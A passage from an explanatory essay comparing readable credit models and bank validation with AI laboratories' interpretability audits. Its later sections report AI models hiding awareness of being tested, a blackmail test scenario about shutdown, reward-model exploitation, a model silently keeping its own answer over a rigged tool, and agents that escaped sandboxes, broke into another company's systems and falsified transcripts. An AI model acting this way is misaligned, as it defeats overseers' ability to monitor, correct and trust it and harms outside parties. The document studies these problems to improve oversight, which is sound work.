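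Complexity can also cause errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does.

### Readable models for credit

A readable credit model can be more flexible than a simple formula. An additive model gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results:

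log odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A validator can plot each variable's curve in an additive model and see how that variable affects the prediction at every value. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves are step functions.

An additive model cannot represent interactions unless its developers add terms for them. In the earlier example, the risk was 4% with neither high utilisation nor a late payment, 6% or 8% with only one of them, and 16% with both. An additive model that matched the first three figures would predict 11.8% for an applicant with both problems. A lender with an approval threshold of 10% would still reject the applicant. A term for that pair of variables would correct the prediction, but 30 variables form 435 pairs, and a model that included them all would be hard to read.

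Developers can also impose monotonic constraints, which allow the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a variable rises. When the software builds a tree, it rejects any split that would give applicants with higher utilisation a lower risk, all else being equal. Rudin places such models on a spectrum between opaque and fully transparent. A boosted ensemble with these constraints still has thousands of splits, but a validator knows the direction of each constrained variable's effect without SHAP.

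In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners held a competition to explain opaque models, using about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead. It calculated a separate risk score for each group of related variables and combined the scores. The team reported that this model was as accurate as the best opaque models they had tried. But one of the variables already summarised other measures of risk, which probably made it easier for a simple model to do well.

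A benchmark from August 2026 gives a very different result. Pratama and Tseng compared a logistic regression with several complex models on the data set they used to audit written explanations. The test included 6,517 applications, 1,422 of which ended in default. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

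| Model | AUC | Defaults missed | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 473 | 570 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.936 | 410 | 22 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 370 | 44 |
| Combination of five models | 0.954 | 364 | 40 |

The random forest missed 103 fewer defaults than the logistic regression and wrongly rejected 526 fewer people, a difference that would matter to lenders. But the benchmark did not include an additive model, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from interactions between variables and how much from nonlinear effects of single variables, which an interpretable model could also have learned.

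Blattner and Spiess's complex models also beat their simpler ones, but some of that advantage may have come from the many extra variables the complex models used. To measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model, a lender would have to give both kinds of model the same variables and put equal work into each.

### The case for keeping complex models

A small gain in accuracy can add up over a large portfolio. In the benchmark, the combination of five models caught only six more defaults than the random forest and wrongly rejected four fewer people. At the same rates, a lender with a million applications would catch about 900 more defaults and wrongly reject about 600 fewer people. But the six extra defaults could easily be due to chance, since the margins of error for the two models overlap almost completely. If a missed default costs ten times as much as a wrongful rejection,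 the combination reduces total costs by 1.7% compared with the random forest, while replacing the logistic regression with the random forest reduces them by 29%.

Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) argues more broadly that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". It also claims that lenders that switched to Zest AI's models often approved 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers without taking more risk. Zest AI sells machine learning models for underwriting, so it has a direct interest in these conclusions, and the 40% figure is its own report about its customers.

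Its argument about readability is more persuasive. Even simple underwriting models use a few dozen variables, and many of those are ratios of other quantities. A large weight may have little effect if the variable hardly differs between applicants. Lenders therefore use computers to work out reason codes for simple models too, and they still have to choose a baseline, as with the invented scorecard.

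Zest AI also argues that lenders can test explanations of complex models. Its own test replaces the values of the variables behind a stated reason with those of approved borrowers and measures the effect. Tests by Blattner and Spiess partly support this argument. Signed SHAP clearly beat randomly chosen variables, but improving the reasons it identified seldom got an applicant approved.

An interpretable model can also use a variable that is itself hard to interpret. In Pratama and Tseng's data, one variable was a loan grade from A to G, which already reflected the applicant's credit history. The complex model relied heavily on the grade, and a record of past default ranked only 16th of 17 variables by attribution. A notice based on those attributions might name the grade and leave out the default that helped to determine it. An additive model that relied on the same grade would have the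 same problem, even if its curves were easy to read.

### Building labelled concepts into a language model

Nobody can write a competitive language model as a scorecard, but developers can make part of one readable. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe. Guide Labs has built a product around the model, so it also has an interest in the results. The method works as follows:

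1. A language model tags 44 million short passages with their topics, purpose and tone. Software merges the tags into about 33,000 named concepts.
2. A smaller model uses these concepts to label more than a trillion tokens of training text.
3. The developers insert a concept module between the main network's last layer and the output. It rewrites the network's activity as a sum of named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts, and a remainder.
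4. They train everything together. The model has to predict missing words and the labels on each passage, while keeping the named and unnamed concepts as separate as possible.

The score for each possible output token is then an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose Steerling gives the word "goal" a score of 10, with 3 points from the concept "football", 1 from "competition", 5 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. We can read this like a credit scorecard. Sparse autoencoders also divide a model's activity into concepts, but researchers fit them after the model is trained, while Steerling has to use its concepts to produce each word.

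Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the output scores, and 89% after the model was trained to follow instructions. These figures include unnamed concepts, so the "goal" example would count as 90% even though named concepts supplied only 4 of the 10 points. When the researchers removed the remainder from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

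Concept names may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be correct, but the name would mislead the reader.

The biggest limitation is that the sum covers only the last step. The main network still determines how strongly each concept is active, and it is as hard to read as any other. A lender would be in a similar position if an opaque network rated each applicant's "reliability" and "financial stress" and a scorecard then added up the ratings. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made the entire model understandable.

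Steerling reduces one problem with attributing outputs to tokens. It is trained to fill in words replaced by a special "hidden" token, so researchers can use that token as the baseline instead of deleting words and creating text unlike its training data. However, their attribution method, integrated gradients, also uses blends of the hidden token and the real word, which do not occur in training.

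Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but their developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on accuracy. To measure that effect, we would need a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module.

The researchers did make such comparisons with smaller models, at budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. They concluded that the module reduces accuracy by a small amount that stays the same at every scale. But the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling. This handicapped the smallest models and, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, made improvement with scale look faster than it probably is. Their best forecast for Steerling's prediction error was 2.61, slightly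 better than the actual 2.72.

### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the computation itself readable. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the connection weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. They gradually reduced the number kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

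The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They removed components by fixing each one's activity at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double, and the circuit for it had just nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded which kind it was, and an attention head copied this to the end of the text. The circuit could do the task almost perfectly with the other components switched off, and removing it severely damaged the model's performance.

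Another circuit determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging the signal over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average and predicted that the model would then leave out a bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found this flaw much as a validator finds one by reading a scorecard, and their successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation that merely fits past outputs.

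A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that people could understand a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They write that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that large parts of the models' computation remain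 uninterpreted.

One possible way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activity at each layer. The ordinary model would perform the tasks, and researchers would interpret the sparse one. Early results are promising, but Rudin's objection applies again because the sparse model would be an explanation of another model. Researchers would have to test its faithfulness, as they do with transcoders.

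### What readability costs at scale

A lender can train an additive model and a boosted ensemble on its own loan applications, compare their errors, and use the additive model if the difference is small. Published differences range from almost none to very large, so a lender shouldn't assume either. The comparison takes little computation and is much easier than proving that an explanation is faithful.

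Frontier developers cannot make this comparison as easily. Steerling provides some evidence that using named concepts need not make a model much worse, but those concepts explain only the model's last step. OpenAI's sparse models have readable steps, but they are far too small to be useful as general assistants. Neither approach has produced a model that is both readable throughout and competitive with the best models.

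Steerling's training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The training ended with imitating example answers and did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, so nobody knows whether the concepts would keep their meanings after it. The concepts mostly describe what a text is about, so an auditor could see that a model was writing about deception but would need different evidence to tell whether it was deceiving its user.

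## Reports from practice: bank validation and laboratory audits compared

No developer can fully interpret a frontier model, so laboratories use partial tools to investigate specific questions, often shortly before a release. Most of what the public knows about the results comes from the laboratories themselves.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Before Anthropic releases a model, it runs simulated scenarios that give the model a chance to do something harmful. In one, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut it down, and the researchers check whether it tries to blackmail him. A good result means little if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but the suspicion may also affect their behaviour when they don't write it down.

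Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into sentences, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without writing it down. In one run, the model did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the tool's description of the model's internal activity included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

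To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description at each one. A language model then checked the descriptions for references to a test, and one reference was enough to flag the transcript. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

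| Source of the transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff using its coding tool | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% was two transcripts out of 50. In both, the user was designing a test, so the tool had probably picked up the topic of the conversation. The share was above 5% in 10 of the 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

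These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rule. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. If only 20 tokens in a 2,000-token response carried the signal, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the tool flagged. Sampling doesn't fully explain this gap, because even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

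Nobody can observe whether a model took a scenario for a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect this and checked whether their measure changed too. For example, they rewrote a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just made the compound. Across 11 tests, more realistic prompts lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the measure is useful for comparing tests, but that a figure of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

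### How the researchers checked individual findings

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the tool's descriptions had referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong corroboration, because they could check the training data without relying on the tool.

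A second case is less clear. The researchers gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. An attribution graph supported this account, because learned features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92". But the descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer. Because no earlier description mentioned deception, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph helps to show where 491 came from, but not whether the model's silence was deceptive.

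The researchers tested a third finding with an intervention. They asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They edited the description of the model's activity to replace the reward with a penalty, then changed the activity to match. This made odd answers more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the original behaviour did not seem to occur in the public version of the model, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment.

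The tool also produced statements that were plainly false. Its output for the rabbit couplet included the statement that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than those about details, and most false statements were at least related to the subject. But the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

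Anyone can catch these errors by reading the prompt. A false claim that the model suspected a test would be much harder to catch, and the researchers' error rates do not cover such claims. The verbaliser is a language model, so it might infer what a model would plausibly be thinking and describe that instead of what the activity contains.

A test with a known answer gives a better idea of the tool's reliability. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor then had to find the motive behind these habits. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had natural-language autoencoders but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability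 tools.

The choice of layer could also determine whether an auditor saw a problem, as the choice of baseline can in SHAP. The descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model covered some of the odd habits but never the scoring system.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and thought that most existing techniques struggled with large models that carry out long tasks.

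The team now starts with a practical problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Such tasks include finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. In 2024 the team mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity, without knowing how much error was acceptable. A lender would make a similar mistake if it chose a surrogate model by its overall agreement with the loan model and never checked whether the two agreed on rejected applicants.

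The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model was being tested. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and Nanda argues that ambitious reverse engineering was useless for this problem. But the 8% is uncertain, because altering a model's activity can cause bad behaviour as a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call it a core difficulty to distinguish this side effect from misalignment the model had been hiding.

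Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are to detect misaligned behaviour that is not apparent from a model's written output and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it continues some basic research.

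This is partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers increasingly need to explain what went wrong.

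Both changes bring interpretability closer to bank validation, because a practical task gives researchers a result to check. The task can still mislead them. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a benchmark while missing every strategic lie. The shift also leaves less time for general research, which might help with dangers that nobody has yet turned into a task.

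### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that complete understanding may be much closer than most researchers think. While at OpenAI, he helped establish the view that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both.

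In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of the apparent messiness of neural networks to flaws in early designs and to weak tools. At first, he could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model he studied. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the units he counted have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

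He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One researcher might count that as one job and another as several.

Critics responded quickly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

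Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because labelling parts is different from understanding how they work together. A validator could read all 7,000 tests in the boosted ensemble described earlier and still not know why the model rejected an applicant. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons instead of a transcoder that may compute things differently, but they would still have to work out how millions of neurons interact.

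Later evidence partly supports him. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons in openly available models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. So neurons are useful for some safety work even if most of the network remains unexplained.

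### Bank and laboratory review, point by point

Anthropic has published enough about its procedures to compare them with those of a bank. Other laboratories may do more or less.

| Bank practice | Equivalent at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| A stated use for each explanation | Partial: guidance in research papers |
| Reviewers separate from developers | Partial: internal and outside reviews of risk reports |
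| Records that others can follow | Yes, with some material withheld |
| Monitoring after release | Yes, with gaps |
| Authority to restrict a model | Yes, under the company's own policy |

A bank has to decide what each explanation is for, because signed SHAP values suit a notice to an applicant, while absolute values suit an overview of the portfolio. In the closest equivalent from AI interpretability, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using natural-language autoencoders to generate hypotheses, then testing those with other methods. Anthropic similarly writes that it tries to corroborate findings before fully trusting them. This advice is sensible, but an auditor could not enforce it because it describes how the researchers work rather than setting a rule.

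The separation of reviewers from developers is further along. Anthropic (2025) had an internal team and the evaluation group METR review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and published both reviews. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

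At least one of these reviews looks like the effective challenge that bank supervisors ask for. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk from models that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the relevant tests had become too easy, so the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. But reviewing a risk report differs from independently rerunning an explanation. Anthropic built natural-language autoencoders and also used them to audit its own models. It has released the code and versions for open models, so outsiders can test the method, though not on Claude.

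Banks document a model so that someone unfamiliar with it can understand how it works and where it fails. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) serves a similar purpose. It sets out the company's claims about misalignment one by one, and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review by Claude, which a bank would be unlikely to count as independent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to withhold sensitive details from these reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* publicly lists the company's past safety goals, with their target dates and results.

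Good documents are of limited use if nobody can rerun the model. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Similarly, a bank validator who could not rerun the model behind a disputed loan decision could not test the explanation for it.

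Laboratories also monitor models in use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitoring that now covers most of the company's internal use of frontier agents. Such systems can fail unnoticed, as a bank's can. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

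Natural-language autoencoders require too much compute for this kind of monitoring. They generate about 500 tokens to describe the activity at a single token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider them impractical for describing every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An investigator can use them on a suspicious passage, but must first find the passage with a method that requires less compute, such as a linear probe.

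A bank's reviewers also need the authority to stop a model or limit its use. Anthropic reports restricting its own work in this way by keeping some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and the company revised it at least five times between its adoption in September 2023 and April 2026. The current US guidance on model risk is not enforceable either, but a bank cannot rewrite it, and the lending laws apply whatever the bank's policy says.

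### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank eventually learns whether its predictions were right. If defaults run well above the forecast, the validator can check whether the explanations had pointed to the problem.

Harmful behaviour in a frontier model may be far too rare for such a check to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A laboratory that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing. If it sees nothing, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. In 100 million conversations with users, we would expect about 100 dangerous ones.

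More tests would help only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The outcome can also be hard to recognise. Lenders can look up a missed payment in their records, but researchers have no record of whether a model suspected it was being tested and didn't say so.

Because a loan model has a single use, a validator can also check it on a representative sample of applicants. No sample covers everything people might ask a frontier model to do. Anthropic's explanation of the Russian replies was well supported, but it helps little in predicting how the model would behave if it found a password while repairing a website.

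The biggest difference is that an adverse action notice explains one decision the lender has already made, while a safety audit has to support conclusions about cases nobody has seen. The notice can be completely accurate even if it would not apply to the next applicant. The description from the blackmail test may correctly explain why Claude left Kyle alone, but the auditor needs to know what Claude would do if nothing suggested a test. Anthropic tried to find this out for Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing signs of test awareness, and a local explanation of the original response could not replace that experiment.

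### Case studies and paperwork

Laboratories decide which investigations to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their case studies partly to show readers what the tool's output looks like, so we cannot use them to estimate how often it misled researchers. The test with the hidden motive produces a success rate, but the researchers influenced how the automated grader scored it. They changed earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internal activity, then adjusted the rules until the grades matched their own on 22 reports. They had good reason to, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the result would be more convincing if an outside group had set the rules in advance.

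The researchers report many of their tool's failures, including the false statements and the experiment that outsiders may be unable to repeat. That makes their successes more credible. But published successes are weak evidence of how often interpretability helps when something goes wrong. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report on the July incident and did not find the word "interpretability" in either.

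Bank validation can also become routine paperwork, as when a validator merely reruns the developers' SHAP software, and the same could easily happen at laboratories. Laboratories are already acquiring formal credentials. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, but a company can meet such a standard and still rely on a wrong explanation.

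A review that changes something is a better sign. A validator may send a model back to its developers, or researchers may trace a strange reply to faulty training data. Banks and laboratories could publish the number of such cases, along with the number of reviews that found nothing.
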